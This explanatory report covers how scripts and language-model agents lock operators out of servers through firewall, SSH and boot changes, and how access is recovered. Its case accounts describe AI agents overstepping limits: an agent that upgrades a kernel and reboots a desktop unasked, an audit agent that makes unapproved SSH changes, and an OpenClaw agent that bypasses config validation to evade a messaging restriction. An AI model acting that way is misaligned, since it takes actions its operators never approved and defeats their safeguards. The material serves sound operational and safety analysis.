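# Automated agents that lock themselves out of machines: configuration changes, rollback and out-of-band recovery

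## Remote access and how a machine becomes unreachable

A company rents a Linux server in a data centre and tells a software agent to make it more secure. The agent logs in over the network, finds no active firewall (a filter that decides which network traffic may enter or leave the machine) and turns one on without first adding a rule to allow remote logins. The server keeps running but now discards every new remote login attempt, including those from the agent and the company's staff. One command would turn the firewall off, but it would have to be sent through a remote login, which the firewall blocks.

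On Debian and Ubuntu, two widespread versions of Linux, the firewall in the example would probably be ufw. According to its manual page, Debian's *ufw* (2023), it denies incoming connections by default once enabled. It prompts for confirmation when someone enables it over a remote login, but the option `--force` suppresses the prompt. *Setting up the UFW firewall without locking yourself out*, by the hosting company KernelHost, recommends that option for scripts, which would otherwise hang waiting for an answer. The prompt therefore tends not to appear when software enables the firewall.

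The agent may also fail to notice that it has locked itself out. The manual page warns that enabling ufw may drop existing connections. KernelHost reports that on current Debian and Ubuntu systems the running session survives, because ufw includes a rule allowing traffic on connections that are already open, and only the next login fails, perhaps the following morning. A commenter on Ubuntu's bug tracker (Launchpad, *Comment 1 for bug 1186600*) gives the same explanation and finds the program's warning misleading. These accounts do not strictly conflict, since the manual describes a possibility and the other two describe the usual case. An agent that keeps one session open would see its later commands succeed and could report the job as done, while an agent that opens a new connection for each command would be blocked at once.

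### From a typed command to a running one

Administrators usually manage a remote Linux machine through SSH (Secure Shell), the standard encrypted protocol for logging in to another machine and running commands on it. The server runs a program called sshd, which accepts SSH connections. A command typed on a laptop passes through several components before it runs on the server, and each of them has to work.

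The laptop first translates the server's name into a numerical address, then sends its data through a chain of routers to that address. If the name lookup alone fails, the operator can type the numerical address instead. Faults in the server's own network settings are more serious, because a machine with the wrong address, or with no working route for its replies, cannot communicate with other machines. *How to Troubleshoot SSH Connectivity Issues*, from the hosting company DigitalOcean, lists incorrect network configuration among the mistakes that can lock a customer out permanently.

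The connection may then have to pass through more than one firewall. Firewalls commonly filter by port, the number that identifies which program a connection is for. SSH uses port 22 unless someone changes it, and some public networks block that port for laptops connected to them. A firewall rule on the server can also admit only certain source addresses, so an operator can lose access when their internet provider assigns them a new address, even though nobody has changed the server. Rate limits can also block access, and they affect software more than people. The `limit` rule in ufw denies connections from any address that attempts six or more within 30 seconds. KernelHost warns that backup scripts and deployment tools can exceed that limit and lock themselves out.

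Once traffic passes the firewall, sshd must be running and listening on the address and port the client uses. An agent that moves SSH to another port as a security measure but leaves the firewall open only for port 22 breaks access, even though each setting is valid alone. An sshd that listens only on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the machine itself. KernelHost explains that on Ubuntu 24.04 a separate part of the operating system opens the port for sshd, so the port number that sshd reports in its test mode may not be the one in use. An administrator who opens the reported port in the firewall can lose access at the next login.

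The error message on the laptop can help locate the fault. "Connection timed out" means that no reply came back. "Connection refused" usually means that the request reached the machine but was not accepted, for example because sshd was not running. The message is not conclusive, because a firewall can either ignore unwanted traffic or answer it with a rejection. Both DigitalOcean and *Locked Out of VPS*, from the smaller hosting company DeluxHost, list firewall rules as a possible cause of either message.

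Once the connection is open, the two sides have to identify themselves. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, divide the protocol into three layers:

- a transport layer, which encrypts the connection and proves the server's identity to the client
- a user authentication layer, which proves the user's identity to the server
- a connection layer, which carries the commands and their output.

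The server proves its identity with a host key, and the client compares that key with a copy saved from earlier connections. If an agent reinstalls the server or generates new host keys, the server's key no longer matches the saved copy and the client may refuse to connect. The operator can fix this from the laptop by deleting the old copy. An unattended script with strict checking stops until someone deletes it.

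Users most often prove their identity with a password or a key pair. With a key pair, the user keeps the private key and the server stores the matching public key in the file `authorized_keys`. Security guides commonly advise disabling password logins. The *OpenSSH* page of ArchWiki, the Arch Linux documentation, gives this advice but warns readers to install keys for every account that needs access first. An agent that disables passwords without installing those keys locks out everyone who relied on a password.

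sshd can refuse a login even when the key is correct. According to its manual page, *sshd(8)*, it checks whether the account is accessible, whichever authentication method the user chose, and rejects accounts that an administrator has locked or put on a list of denied users. Most Linux systems mark an account as locked with an exclamation mark at the start of the stored password. The manual page therefore tells administrators who want to disable a password but keep key logins to put a different value in that field. An agent could easily confuse disabling a password with locking the account.

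After these checks, sshd takes on the user's permissions, moves to the user's home directory and passes the command to the user's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the shell is missing or damaged, the login fails even with the right key. The last component is privilege, because only the administrator account, root, can change most system settings. Many servers refuse direct root logins for safety, so operators log in as ordinary users and then get root rights through a program called sudo. If an agent damages sudo's settings, the operator can still log in and inspect the machine but cannot make repairs that require root.

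Remote access needs all these components to work, so one fault is enough to end it, and one fault can hide another. In rentierdigital.xyz's *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, a server owner describes asking an AI tool for a security and performance audit and getting seven system changes in thirty seconds. One change put a syntax error into sshd's configuration, and another emptied root's `authorized_keys` file. The tool then restarted SSH, which did not come back up. By this account, fixing the syntax error would have brought sshd back, but the owner still could not have logged in as root with their usual key.

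### Reload, restart and reboot

Editing a configuration file often has no immediate effect, because the running program keeps using the settings it read earlier. An agent has to make the program read the new ones, and how it does so determines when a mistake takes effect. On most current Linux systems, the usual tool for this is systemctl, which controls the software that starts and supervises services.

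According to the *systemctl(1)* manual page, a reload asks a running service to reread its own configuration, while a restart stops the service and then starts it. Reloading is less disruptive for many services, but the difference is smaller for sshd, which rereads its configuration by executing itself again. A syntax error in the file can therefore prevent sshd from starting after a reload as well as after a restart, unless something tests the file first.

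Restarting sshd generally leaves open sessions running. According to the guide *sshd*, from SSH Communications Security, one master process listens for new connections and separate processes serve the existing ones, and a restart normally replaces only the master. Administrators can therefore change settings without interrupting users, but an agent can also restart sshd with a broken configuration and keep working in its old session while the server refuses new connections. ArchWiki advises running `sshd -t` before any restart to check that the configuration is valid and the keys are sound. The command does not check whether the intended user can log in, so a valid file that admits only the wrong account passes.

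A reboot restarts the whole operating system from what is on the disk. It ends every session, including any that someone could have used to repair a fault. It also activates saved changes that had not yet taken effect, so an error in a network configuration file may do no harm for weeks and then cut off the machine at its next routine reboot.

Hosting companies give different advice about rebooting an unreachable machine. DigitalOcean suggests it early, saying that it resolves many connectivity problems. KernelHost tells customers locked out by ufw that rebooting won't help, because ufw reloads its saved rules at startup. The advice applies to different faults, since a reboot can clear a crashed process or a firewall rule that existed only in memory, but not a mistake in the saved configuration.

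### In-band and out-of-band access

SSH is a form of in-band access, which means it uses the same network, login service and settings as the system the operator is managing. In-band access is cheap, convenient and usually sufficient, but a change to the system can also affect the operator's ability to reach it.

Out-of-band access is management access that keeps working when the managed system's own network or login service has failed. Providers of rented servers often include it in some form. For instance, *Troubleshooting firewall issues on Compute Instances*, from the cloud provider Akamai, describes a console that does not depend on the server's network connection. The company in the opening example could use such a console to switch off its firewall, but an agent that held only an SSH key could not use the console.

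The term "out-of-band" has a slightly different meaning in security work. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes an alternate communication path that isolates management traffic from operational traffic, chiefly to keep attackers away from network equipment. The agency regards a physically separate network as the most secure design, but it also accepts virtual separation because it costs less. With virtual separation, both kinds of traffic share the same cables and only the configuration keeps them apart.

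Virtual separation protects less well against lockouts because a fault in a shared cable or switch can cut both paths at once. A shared login service creates the same risk. NSA advises against using one authentication server for both networks because an intruder could use it to cross from one to the other. If that server fails, operators may also be unable to log in through either path. Whether a channel counts as out-of-band for recovery therefore depends on what has failed.

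### Agents and lockouts

Here, an agent is software that chooses and carries out changes without a person issuing each command. In a language-model agent, the choices are made by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including commands. Older automation chooses by fixed rules. For example, fail2ban reads a server's logs and blocks any address with too many failed logins. DeluxHost lists it among the usual reasons customers cannot reach their own machines.

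This report covers both fixed-rule automation and language-model agents because a firewall applies the same rule whether a language model, a script or a person wrote it, and the operator faces the same recovery problem afterwards. Fixed-rule automation also has a much longer record, particularly at large operators. It makes changes that somebody wrote down in advance, possibly on thousands of machines, whereas a language-model agent can take steps that nobody specified. The owner who asked only for an audit reports such a case.

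In a lockout, a machine still exists, and may still run, but its operators can no longer reach it by their normal route. They may be able to restore access within minutes if they have a console, but without one they may need a technician on site or a replacement machine. Customers may not notice the lockout, since a web server can continue to serve pages until something on it needs to be changed.

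Data deletion is a separate kind of harm, since the operator may still have full access to the machine but need a backup to restore what was on it. A lockout may leave the data intact but out of reach, so the operator needs another way in. A deletion can also cause a lockout. DigitalOcean names an accidental recursive delete command, which removes a directory and everything below it, as one way to lose access permanently, and the loss of a single `authorized_keys` file is enough to cause a lockout.

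A lockout occurs when somebody with permission to use a machine loses access to it, with or without an attacker. An intrusion, in which somebody gains access without permission, can look similar from the outside at first, because the intruder may change the keys to keep the owner out. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, also sometimes disables a server's networking when it detects abusive activity. In that case, the operator should contact the company and leave the firewall rules alone.

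Four kinds of evidence bear on how agents cause lockouts and what prevents them, and they differ in reliability. Personal accounts often give the closest view of what a language-model agent did, but they usually rest on one person's telling. People also tend to publish striking cases, so these accounts show that something can happen but give little evidence of how often. Operators' incident reports draw on internal logs and are stronger evidence of causes and sequence, although the operator decides what to disclose and mostly large failures receive a public report. Controlled tests are the best basis for a failure rate because researchers can fix the conditions and count the outcomes, but a rate measured on the tested systems and tasks may not apply to production machines. Technical specifications and manuals are dependable on what a program should do in a given version, but contain no evidence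 about how people or agents use it. The usual behaviour can also differ from the documented risk, as with the ufw warning about dropped sessions.

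## Why an agent can make a change it cannot undo

Most configuration changes are easy to reverse. An agent that sets the wrong time zone on a server can log in again and correct it. But a change to a firewall or a login service can cut off the access the agent needs to reverse it.

### The recoverability condition

Three definitions are enough to state when a change is recoverable:

- s is the state of the system, meaning all the settings in force at one moment, including firewall rules, accounts, keys and the configuration of sshd
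- a channel is a route through which somebody can change settings, such as an SSH login, a session that is already open or the hosting company's console
- C(s) is the set of channels that work while the system is in state s.

Suppose an agent changes a setting x, moving the system from state s to state s′. Someone outside the machine can undo the change only if C(s′) still contains a channel that reaches x, meaning one whose user has permission to change x. An ordinary user's login, for example, does not reach the firewall unless that user can get root rights. A program on the machine itself may restore the old setting without such a channel, which is how timed rollback works.

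To undo a change, an agent needs a channel in C(s′), the set of channels available after the change. It can reset the time zone because no channel depends on it, but it may be unable to restore the firewall settings because changing them may have removed the channel it needs. An agent that has just logged in may miss this difference and conclude that it can reverse any change, because it knows that its own connection is in C(s), the set available before the change.

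Whether a change can be undone depends partly on the access available to whoever is trying to undo it. Staff with a console password can recover from a change that an agent with only an SSH key cannot undo.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a similar requirement for AI agents' actions in general. They say an earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, an actor can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A saved copy of the old firewall rules provides the record, but an agent that can no longer log in cannot write the rules back. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access and credentials as "hard to recover" and suggest that an agent ask before each one. This classification is based on judgement, since their experiments covered files, databases, version control and browser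 tabs but not permission changes.

Even if an agent still has a way to reach the machine, restoring an old file can erase other people's later changes. In the file experiments, eight trials included later work by another writer, and restoring a complete earlier copy erased that work in all eight. Similarly, an agent that regains access and restores last week's firewall file could delete a rule that a colleague has added since.

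### A firewall that admits the wrong port

Suppose that sshd listens on port 2222, the firewall is off, and an agent has logged in with root access. There are three ways into the machine: new SSH logins on port 2222, the agent's open session, and the hosting company's console. To keep SSH available, the agent runs `ufw allow OpenSSH` before enabling the firewall with `ufw --force enable`.

`OpenSSH` is a profile, a ready-made rule that comes with the SSH server package. The tutorial *Secure access* says that the profile should list only port 22, and that an administrator who has moved SSH to another port must allow that port instead. The agent has therefore opened port 22, where no program is listening, while the firewall discards new connections to port 2222. C(s′) contains the open session and the console. Once the session closes, only the console remains, and the agent cannot use it.

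The agent followed the recommended order and still lost access. It may also struggle to find the fault, because no rule blocks port 2222. The hosting company VPSDime explains in *Commands to allow SSH access in common firewalls* that most such lockouts come from the default policy, which applies to traffic that matches no rule. ufw can list the ports on which programs are listening and the rules that may affect each one, but according to Debian's manual page, the list omits the default policy. Port 2222 would appear with no rule beside it, and an agent could misread this as meaning that the port is unrestricted.

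The default policy can also defeat an attempted repair. On machines that use iptables, a lower-level Linux firewall tool, the command `iptables -F` deletes all rules but leaves the policy in place. VPSDime warns that a user whose policy is to drop traffic stays locked out until they reset the policy as well. With the same policy, an agent can lock itself out by deleting all rules to start afresh, because this removes the rule that admitted SSH. It would probably lose its open session too, since no rule would accept traffic on existing connections.

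### A valid file that admits nobody

On another server, the operators log in with a password. An agent follows common security advice and sets `PasswordAuthentication no` in sshd's configuration, but nobody has installed a working public key. The agent runs `sshd -t`, which finds no error, and reloads sshd. The server then refuses every new SSH login.

Disabling ordinary SSH password logins can remove the last way into one system but not another, depending on their other settings. SSH also has a keyboard-interactive login method, in which the server sends questions and may ask for a password. orthogonal.info's *SSH Server Hardening in 2026* (2026) warns that this method can keep password logins open after an administrator has disabled the ordinary one. Debian's package already turns keyboard-interactive logins off, according to man.cx's *SSHD_CONFIG(5)*.

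The syntax check passes because `sshd -t` does not test whether a user can log in, and the keys it checks are the server's own host keys. According to the manual page *sshd*, the option `-T` also prints the settings that sshd would apply, and adding `-C` shows those for a particular user. From this output, the agent could learn that keys are the only remaining way to log in, but not whether any user has a key that works.

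A key can also stop working when nobody has touched it. According to *sshd_config(5)*, sshd by default checks the permissions and ownership of a user's files and home directory before accepting a login, so an agent that makes the home directory writable by everyone, perhaps to fix an unrelated web application, can disable a valid key. The manual page also describes an optional file of revoked keys. If sshd cannot read that file, it refuses public-key logins for all users.

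After the change to the SSH password setting, C(s′) again contains any open session and the console. The console still accepts a password because the setting applies only to SSH, but someone has to know the password.

### Hardening steps that cut off a control panel

Both examples follow from documented behaviour. LearnWithHasan's tutorial *Coolify Says "Server Is Not Reachable" After You Hardened Your VPS* describes a July 2026 test that deliberately caused several such failures on one rented Ubuntu 24.04 server. Coolify, a control panel for running web applications on one's own servers, manages each server over SSH, normally logging in as root on port 22 with a single key. It does this even on the machine where it is installed.

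The author applied five common security measures and recorded what happened when the panel's key was next used:

| Security measure | Error on connecting | What identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disable root login | Permission denied (publickey) | Server log records a refused root login |
| Require a phone code from every user | Permission denied (keyboard-interactive) | Detailed client output shows that the key succeeded and a second step failed |
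| Limit the connection rate on port 22 | Connection refused, intermittently | Server log records firewall blocks |
| Move SSH to port 2222 | Connection refused, every time | Server log contains no entry for the attempt |
| Remove the panel's key from root's account | Permission denied (publickey) | Server log records a closed connection but no refused root login |

Disabling root login and removing the key produce identical errors at the client. Only the server's log distinguishes them, and reading it requires access to the server. In this test the author still had access, because the measures were aimed at root and he could log in as an ordinary user, then obtain root rights. The panel lost its only way to connect, as would an agent that uses root's key.

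The rate limit was the hardest of the five to diagnose. With no firewall, all 20 test connections from the panel succeeded. With `ufw limit`, only the first five did, and a plain `allow` rule restored all 20. The block expires after a short wait, so anyone who then tests the connection once by hand finds nothing wrong.

The author restored the panel's access without leaving the server unprotected, but he had to reverse or replace some of the measures. In LearnWithHasan's final configuration, root can log in only by key, the panel's key is back on root's account, root is exempt from the phone code, and fail2ban, which counts failed logins rather than connections, replaces the rate limit. The panel worked with this configuration. The account includes the commands, errors and log lines, so it is good evidence of how each measure breaks access on the tested versions. It covers only one server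 and one panel, so it can't be used to estimate how often people make these mistakes.

### Why the fault stays hidden

An agent could repair either example through its open session if it noticed the fault in time. The same test confirmed this for SSH settings. With root login disabled, the server refused a new root connection, but a root session that was already open kept working, and the author used it to repair the server. A working session therefore doesn't show that a new connection would succeed.

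Some software keeps a session open without showing it to the user. Coolify sends many commands over one shared connection (multiplexing), and it kept reporting the server as reachable for more than ten minutes after root SSH access had stopped working. If an agent's SSH client does the same, a test command could succeed over the old connection even when a new one would fail. For this reason, orthogonal.info advises testing with a new connection that does not use multiplexing. The test also has to come from another machine. LearnWithHasan points out that a connection from the server to itself does not cross the firewall, so it can succeed even when nobody else can reach the server.

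Success messages are little help either. When ufw reports that the firewall is active, the report is correct and the setting may be what the user requested, but the message doesn't show whether the agent can log in again. An agent that judges its work by such messages has no reason to check.

A saved edit to sshd's configuration has no effect until the service reloads or restarts, so the recoverability condition has to hold for both the running settings and those saved on disk. A login test checks only the running settings. If the saved settings are faulty, a reboot activates them and also closes the open session, which was the easiest way to repair them.

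A repair can also fail after a delay. VPSDime notes that a rule added with iptables disappears at the next reboot unless somebody saves it. An agent could restore access with an unsaved rule, test it successfully, and lose access again when the server reboots weeks later. Whoever investigates would probably suspect the reboot first.

An edit can also have no effect. sshd generally uses the first value it finds for a setting, and on Ubuntu it reads a directory of smaller configuration files before the rest of the main file. In the tested Ubuntu image, those files disabled password logins. An agent could read `PasswordAuthentication yes` in the main file, assume that passwords still work as a fallback and delete the last working key. The test also reproduced the Ubuntu 24.04 port mismatch described earlier, in which LearnWithHasan set port 2222 and restarted the service, but the server kept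 listening on 22 even though `sshd -T` reported 2222.

### Retries that trigger bans

Many people and programs retry after a failed login. This is reasonable if the network dropped the connection, but if the server rejected the key, repeated attempts look like password guessing.

Second Brain Chronicles' *Deploy Succeeded. Locked Out Ten Minutes Later* is a site owner's first-hand account of being locked out of a server. After copying 616 files to the server, the owner found that it rejected their SSH key. They retried with variations, and fail2ban banned their address. The correct key was in their password manager, labelled with the name of a former hosting company. The owner opened the server's console but did not know the root password, and had to reset it through the hosting company's website. That evening they got around the ban by connecting through a VPN, which gave them a different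 address.

A ban also hides the original fault. LearnWithHasan triggered a one-hour ban during the tests, and the error changed from "Permission denied" to a timeout. A rejected login is evidence that sshd is running and reachable, whereas a timeout suggests a firewall or network fault. An agent that sees only the latest error may investigate the wrong fault.

Servers without fail2ban can react the same way. Since OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), sshd by default temporarily refuses connections from addresses that repeatedly fail to log in. The defaults in *sshd_config(5)* add a 5-second penalty each time a client disconnects after one or more failed attempts. sshd starts refusing connections once an address has accumulated 15 seconds, and the maximum penalty is 10 minutes. Candler (2025) worked out in *(PerSource)Penalties default perhaps too aggressive?*, a post to a developers' mailing list,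 that three such disconnections are enough to block an address. Connections already open are unaffected.

Legitimate tools can reach that threshold. Candler was answering a user who reported that `ssh-copy-id`, a standard program for installing a public key on a server, had triggered the penalty on a new test machine and failed to install the keys. An agent that ignored this failure and then disabled passwords would repeat the password example above. The bug report *openssh PerSourcePenalties and pam_nologin interaction* describes how attempts to connect while a machine is still starting up also count as failed logins. An agent that reboots a server and tries to connect every second could therefore still be refused once the server is ready, and wrongly conclude that the reboot had failed.

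These penalties expire, so they are less serious than a missing key or a firewall rule. Operators can also exempt trusted management addresses from sshd's penalties, but they have to do this beforehand because adding an exemption requires access to the server.

### What is specific to language-model agents

None of the faults described so far requires a language model. Hosting companies wrote their recovery guides for human customers, and a script that enables a firewall with `--force` makes the same mistake each time it runs. *Documentation*, a change to the manual for the cluster networking software Cilium, adds an emergency recovery method because Cilium's host firewall can make machines unreachable.

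Language-model agents differ partly because they have to infer from a request such as "make this server secure" which settings they may change. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents stay within the scope of harmless tasks. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical prompts, the share of runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

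*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents and found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The software around the model, which supplies its tools and may make it ask for permission, accounted for 56% of the variation in this rate between combinations of software and model, while the model accounted for 21%. The researchers deliberately favoured scenarios that provoked overreach, so 19.51% is not a rate for everyday use. Both tests concern unauthorised actions in general and do not give a rate of lockouts, but they suggest that a vague request for better security may lead an agent to alter access settings the user never mentioned.

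Agents can also make many changes in one batch, as in the audit with seven changes in thirty seconds. If the agent tests access only at the end, it cannot tell which change locked it out, and fixing one fault may only expose the next. People also work in batches, and LearnWithHasan expects most of its readers to have worked through a whole security checklist in one sitting. But a person typing each step has time to notice a refused login before the next one, which an agent sending all the commands in a single script does not.

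An agent may also lack a record of how it reached the machine. It works from its context, which contains the task and the commands and results so far. If it runs commands through a tool that handles the connection, the address, port and user name may be in the tool's settings and never appear in the context. The agent in the firewall example would then have no sign that its own connection used port 2222. A script may lack this information too, but its author could have looked up the port in advance.

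Resetting the agent does not undo its changes to the machine. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always return to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which software can restore only in part. Resetting an agent to the moment before it enabled the firewall erases its record of the change but leaves the firewall on. This reasoning is based on how such agents work rather than on a measurement, and it is unknown whether gaps in context cause many lockouts in practice.

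### From one change to a fleet

A small risk per change can become a large one over many changes. Suppose, for illustration, that each change to a server has a 0.1% chance of locking out its operators and that the changes are independent. The chance of at least one lockout in n changes is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 changes and 63.2% for 1,000. An agent that makes 20 changes a day reaches 1,000 in 50 days.

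Now suppose that an operator sends one change to 500 servers at once. The outcome depends on whether the servers fail separately or together:

| Invented case | Chance of at least one lockout | Average number of servers lost | Chance of losing all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each server fails independently | 39.4% | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| All servers share the same fault | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.1% |

The average loss is the same in both cases, but the recovery work differs greatly. If repairing one server through a console takes 30 minutes, repairing all 500 takes 250 hours. With a shared fault, 999 out of 1,000 changes on average cause no lockouts, so a good record offers limited reassurance. If the operator makes 1,000 such changes, the chance of losing the whole fleet at least once is again 63.2%.

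Real fleets usually fall somewhere between these cases. Fixed-rule automation applies the same instructions everywhere, so shared faults are likely. Copies of one language-model agent may choose different commands on different servers, but they may still share a mistaken assumption, such as that SSH always uses port 22. The servers can also differ. If 60 of the 500 listen on port 2222, the firewall change described earlier locks out only those 60. An operator who first tried the change on one randomly chosen server would have a 12% chance of picking one of them.

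## First-hand accounts of language-model agents that cut off access

People who run language-model agents on their own machines have published several accounts of being locked out by those agents. Each account covers a single computer or installation and describes, in order, what the owner asked for, what rights the agent had, which step cut off access and what it took to get back in.

### A desktop that no longer booted

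In autumn 2024, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wanted to log in to his desktop from his laptop but did not know the desktop's local address. He gave the job to an agent he had built. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which excerpts a report from The Register, describes the agent as a Python program of a few hundred lines. Anthropic's model Claude wrote commands, and the program ran them on the laptop and returned the output to Claude.

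Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot from* reproduces Shlegeris's post. In it, he asked the agent to connect to the computer on his network that was open to SSH, using the username buck. Neowin's summary also lists software updates and security settings as part of the task, but the post contains no such request. Shlegeris told The Register that he had expected the agent to find the desktop and stop.

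The agent's first attempt failed because it did not know the address either. It searched the network with several standard tools and eventually connected. The desktop accepted the laptop's SSH key, so the agent needed no password to log in. The buck account could get root access through sudo.

Shlegeris had walked away and forgotten about the agent. When he returned ten minutes later, it had examined the desktop and upgraded several programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It then found that the machine did not have the new kernel and edited the settings of GRUB, the boot loader that loads the kernel at startup. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue. The agent rebooted the desktop, which then failed to start.

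It is unclear what had gone wrong with the kernel. One Slashdot reader pointed out that a successful upgrade normally updates GRUB as well, and another replied that a newly installed kernel does not always become the default. There may also have been nothing wrong, since a Linux machine keeps running its old kernel until it reboots. An agent that checked the kernel version straight after the upgrade would have seen the old number.

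Until the reboot, the agent had a working root session and could have restored GRUB's earlier settings. The reboot ended that session and put the new settings into effect. The operating system then failed to start, so sshd could not start either, and only someone physically at the desktop could repair it. Neither Neowin nor Slashdot reports how Shlegeris repaired it, how long that took or what he later changed in the agent.

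The agent may have carried on after connecting because of its standing instructions. A Slashdot commenter quotes two of them, which allowed it to install software without asking and directed it to continue without the user's help where it could. The same commenter notes that the desktop displayed a message at login that 227 updates were available. The request that Shlegeris quotes does not contain the word "secure", which counts against another reader's guess that the agent took "secure connection" as an instruction to secure the computer. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the case is a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same request.

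### A server audit that stopped sshd

The server audit mentioned earlier is more recent, and rentierdigital.xyz had reposted the account of it on a site for programmers by mid-April 2026. The owner, who writes as Phil, ran all his projects on a server rented from the hosting company Contabo, and SSH was his only normal way to access it.

He asked an AI assistant to audit the SSH configuration and the server's general performance. It returned seven findings, ranked by severity, and he approved two fixes. One was to disable X11 forwarding, a feature that shows graphical programs from the server on the user's own screen. The other was to stop Ollama, a program for running language models, which was using too much memory. According to rentierdigital.xyz, the agent then did the following within thirty seconds:

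- set `PermitRootLogin` to `no`, which ends direct root logins
- emptied root's `authorized_keys` file
- added `MaxAuthTries 3`, which limits the login attempts on one connection
- added `LoginGraceTime 30`, which disconnects anyone who has not logged in within 30 seconds
- added `AllowUsers phil didier`, which is meant to admit only those two users
- changed the shell of another account so that nobody could log in with it
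- restarted SSH.

The author counts seven modifications, although the last is the restart that applied the others. He approved none of them. At the end he reports that X11 forwarding is off and Ollama has stopped, so somebody made those two changes too, but he does not say when. The agent must have had root rights, since an ordinary user could not have made these changes.

sshd stopped and did not start again. New connections produced the error "Connection refused". The owner also had a private network connection to the server, but it led to the same stopped program and failed in the same way.

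He got back in through Contabo's virtual console, which he had never tested. It shows the server's screen and accepts keystrokes without using sshd. The console garbled input from his French keyboard so badly that he could not type a file path, and he estimates that this accounted for an hour of the two-hour lockout. The agent kept working throughout, so it was evidently running somewhere other than the server. It wrote a small program that sent the right characters to the console to start a script that repaired the SSH file.

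Afterwards the owner added a rule to the agent's permanent instructions never to directly modify SSH or remote services. He also advises stating "no modifications" when requesting an audit, keeping a second SSH session open during changes, and testing the console before an emergency. He is confident that the agent will not repeat the mistake, but the rule is only an instruction to the model and does not block commands. The agent had already gone beyond an approval that named two items.

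The author says this happened because the agent treats an audit as a request to fix everything it finds, and he never told it to fix only two things. His explanation fits the tests described earlier, in which agents overstepped more often when the prompt did not state what the user had authorised. But one incident cannot show that the word "only" would have prevented the problem.

### The faulty line in the SSH file

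The author attributes the failure to two lines, and only one of them can be to blame on a current system. From his description, the end of the file looked roughly like this:

```
Match User didier
    LoginGraceTime 30
AllowUsers phil didier
```

A `Match` line begins a block of settings that apply only to certain connections, here those from the user didier. According to OpenBSD's *sshd_config* manual page, the block continues until the next `Match` line or the end of the file. The `AllowUsers` line is therefore still inside the block, even though it looks separate.

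The manual also lists the settings allowed in such a block, which include `AllowUsers`, `MaxAuthTries` and `PermitRootLogin` but not `LoginGraceTime`. The author is right that `LoginGraceTime` stopped sshd from starting but wrong to call the position of `AllowUsers` a syntax error. He may have had an older version in mind, as Red Hat's *Why do I get "Directive AllowGroups is not allowed* shows that an earlier system rejected the closely related `AllowGroups` there.

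If someone repairing the file deleted only the `LoginGraceTime` line, sshd would start and `sshd -t` would find no error, but `AllowUsers` would apply only when didier logged in. Because didier is on the list of permitted users, the `AllowUsers` line would exclude nobody. The script in this case deleted four lines around the fault, so it may have removed both settings.

Running `sshd -t` before the restart would have caught the original error. The author does not list that test among the agent's actions, although the later repair script included it.

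Fixed-rule automation has caused the same problem. In *sshd_config change on ipa-client-install can prevent sshd from starting up*, pvoborni reported a fault in the installer for FreeIPA, which manages logins across many Linux machines. The installer added its settings to the end of the SSH server's configuration file. If the file already contained a `Match` block, the `UsePAM` setting ended up inside that block, where sshd does not allow it. The fault occurred every time until the developers corrected the installer.

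Another ticket, FreeIPA's *While installing ipa-client SSHD service is failing to start*, includes restart output showing that sshd stopped but failed to start again. A restart stops the working process before confirming that a new one can replace it. Appending a line is also the simplest way to edit a file, and it works on most servers, so a person, an installer and a language model could all come to do it routinely.

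### An OpenClaw agent that stopped its own gateway

OpenClaw is a program that connects language-model agents to chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its central process, the gateway, handles the chat channels, the models and the agents' tools, so the agents go offline when it stops.

*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, a February 2026 blog post, describes such a failure in the voice of the agent involved. The agent's owner, called P, was talking to it on Telegram and asked it to send a link to someone in a WhatsApp group. OpenClaw blocked the message because, by default, a session on one chat service cannot send messages through another.

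The agent then told a different agent, which was connected to the group, to send the message, and repeated the instruction more forcefully, but the other agent did not pass the message on. The first agent also started a sub-agent to send it, but the sub-agent was under the same restriction. P told the agent that he really wanted it to find a way.

The agent found an example in OpenClaw's documentation of a setting that permits messages across services. It twice submitted the setting through `config.patch`, a command for changing OpenClaw's configuration, and the command rejected it as invalid both times. The agent then bypassed the validation by using Python to write the setting into the configuration file, and restarted the gateway.

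The example put a real setting in the wrong part of the file, so the gateway found a key it did not recognise and failed to start properly. P could no longer use the agent, but he could still log in to the computer, read the error in the system log and run commands. This lockout was narrower than the one in the server audit because the owner's access to the machine never depended on the gateway.

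P first ran OpenClaw's repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, which removed the invalid key and restarted the service. The gateway ran for about three seconds, then failed with the same error because the key was back in the file. According to the post, the agent's session was still running with the faulty configuration in memory, and OpenClaw wrote that configuration back to the file during the restart.

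P then stopped the gateway completely, deleted the eleven faulty lines in a text editor and started the gateway again. This repair held because no running process still had an old copy to write back.

The configuration existed in two places, and the repair command had corrected only the copy on disk. The running program could change its configuration file, whereas sshd only reads its own, so P had to stop the program before editing the file. The post includes the gateway's error message and the deleted lines, but no log showing which process restored the key, so that part of the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Stopping the service still made sense, as long as the process responsible belonged to it.

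Once the gateway was running, the agent looked up the schema, which lists the allowed settings and where they belong. It then submitted the setting in the right place through `config.patch`, and the WhatsApp message went out. Looking up the schema after the first rejection would have avoided the outage. The post does not give the time lost.

The agent's operating procedures now include a rule to stop and check the schema when validation rejects a change. The post expresses doubt that a written rule will be enough, and mentions an outage two days earlier, when the agent edited OpenClaw's program files while investigating another fault and took every agent offline. According to OpenClaw's current troubleshooting guide, `openclaw doctor --fix` can also restore a last-known-good configuration.

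### A model name that did not exist

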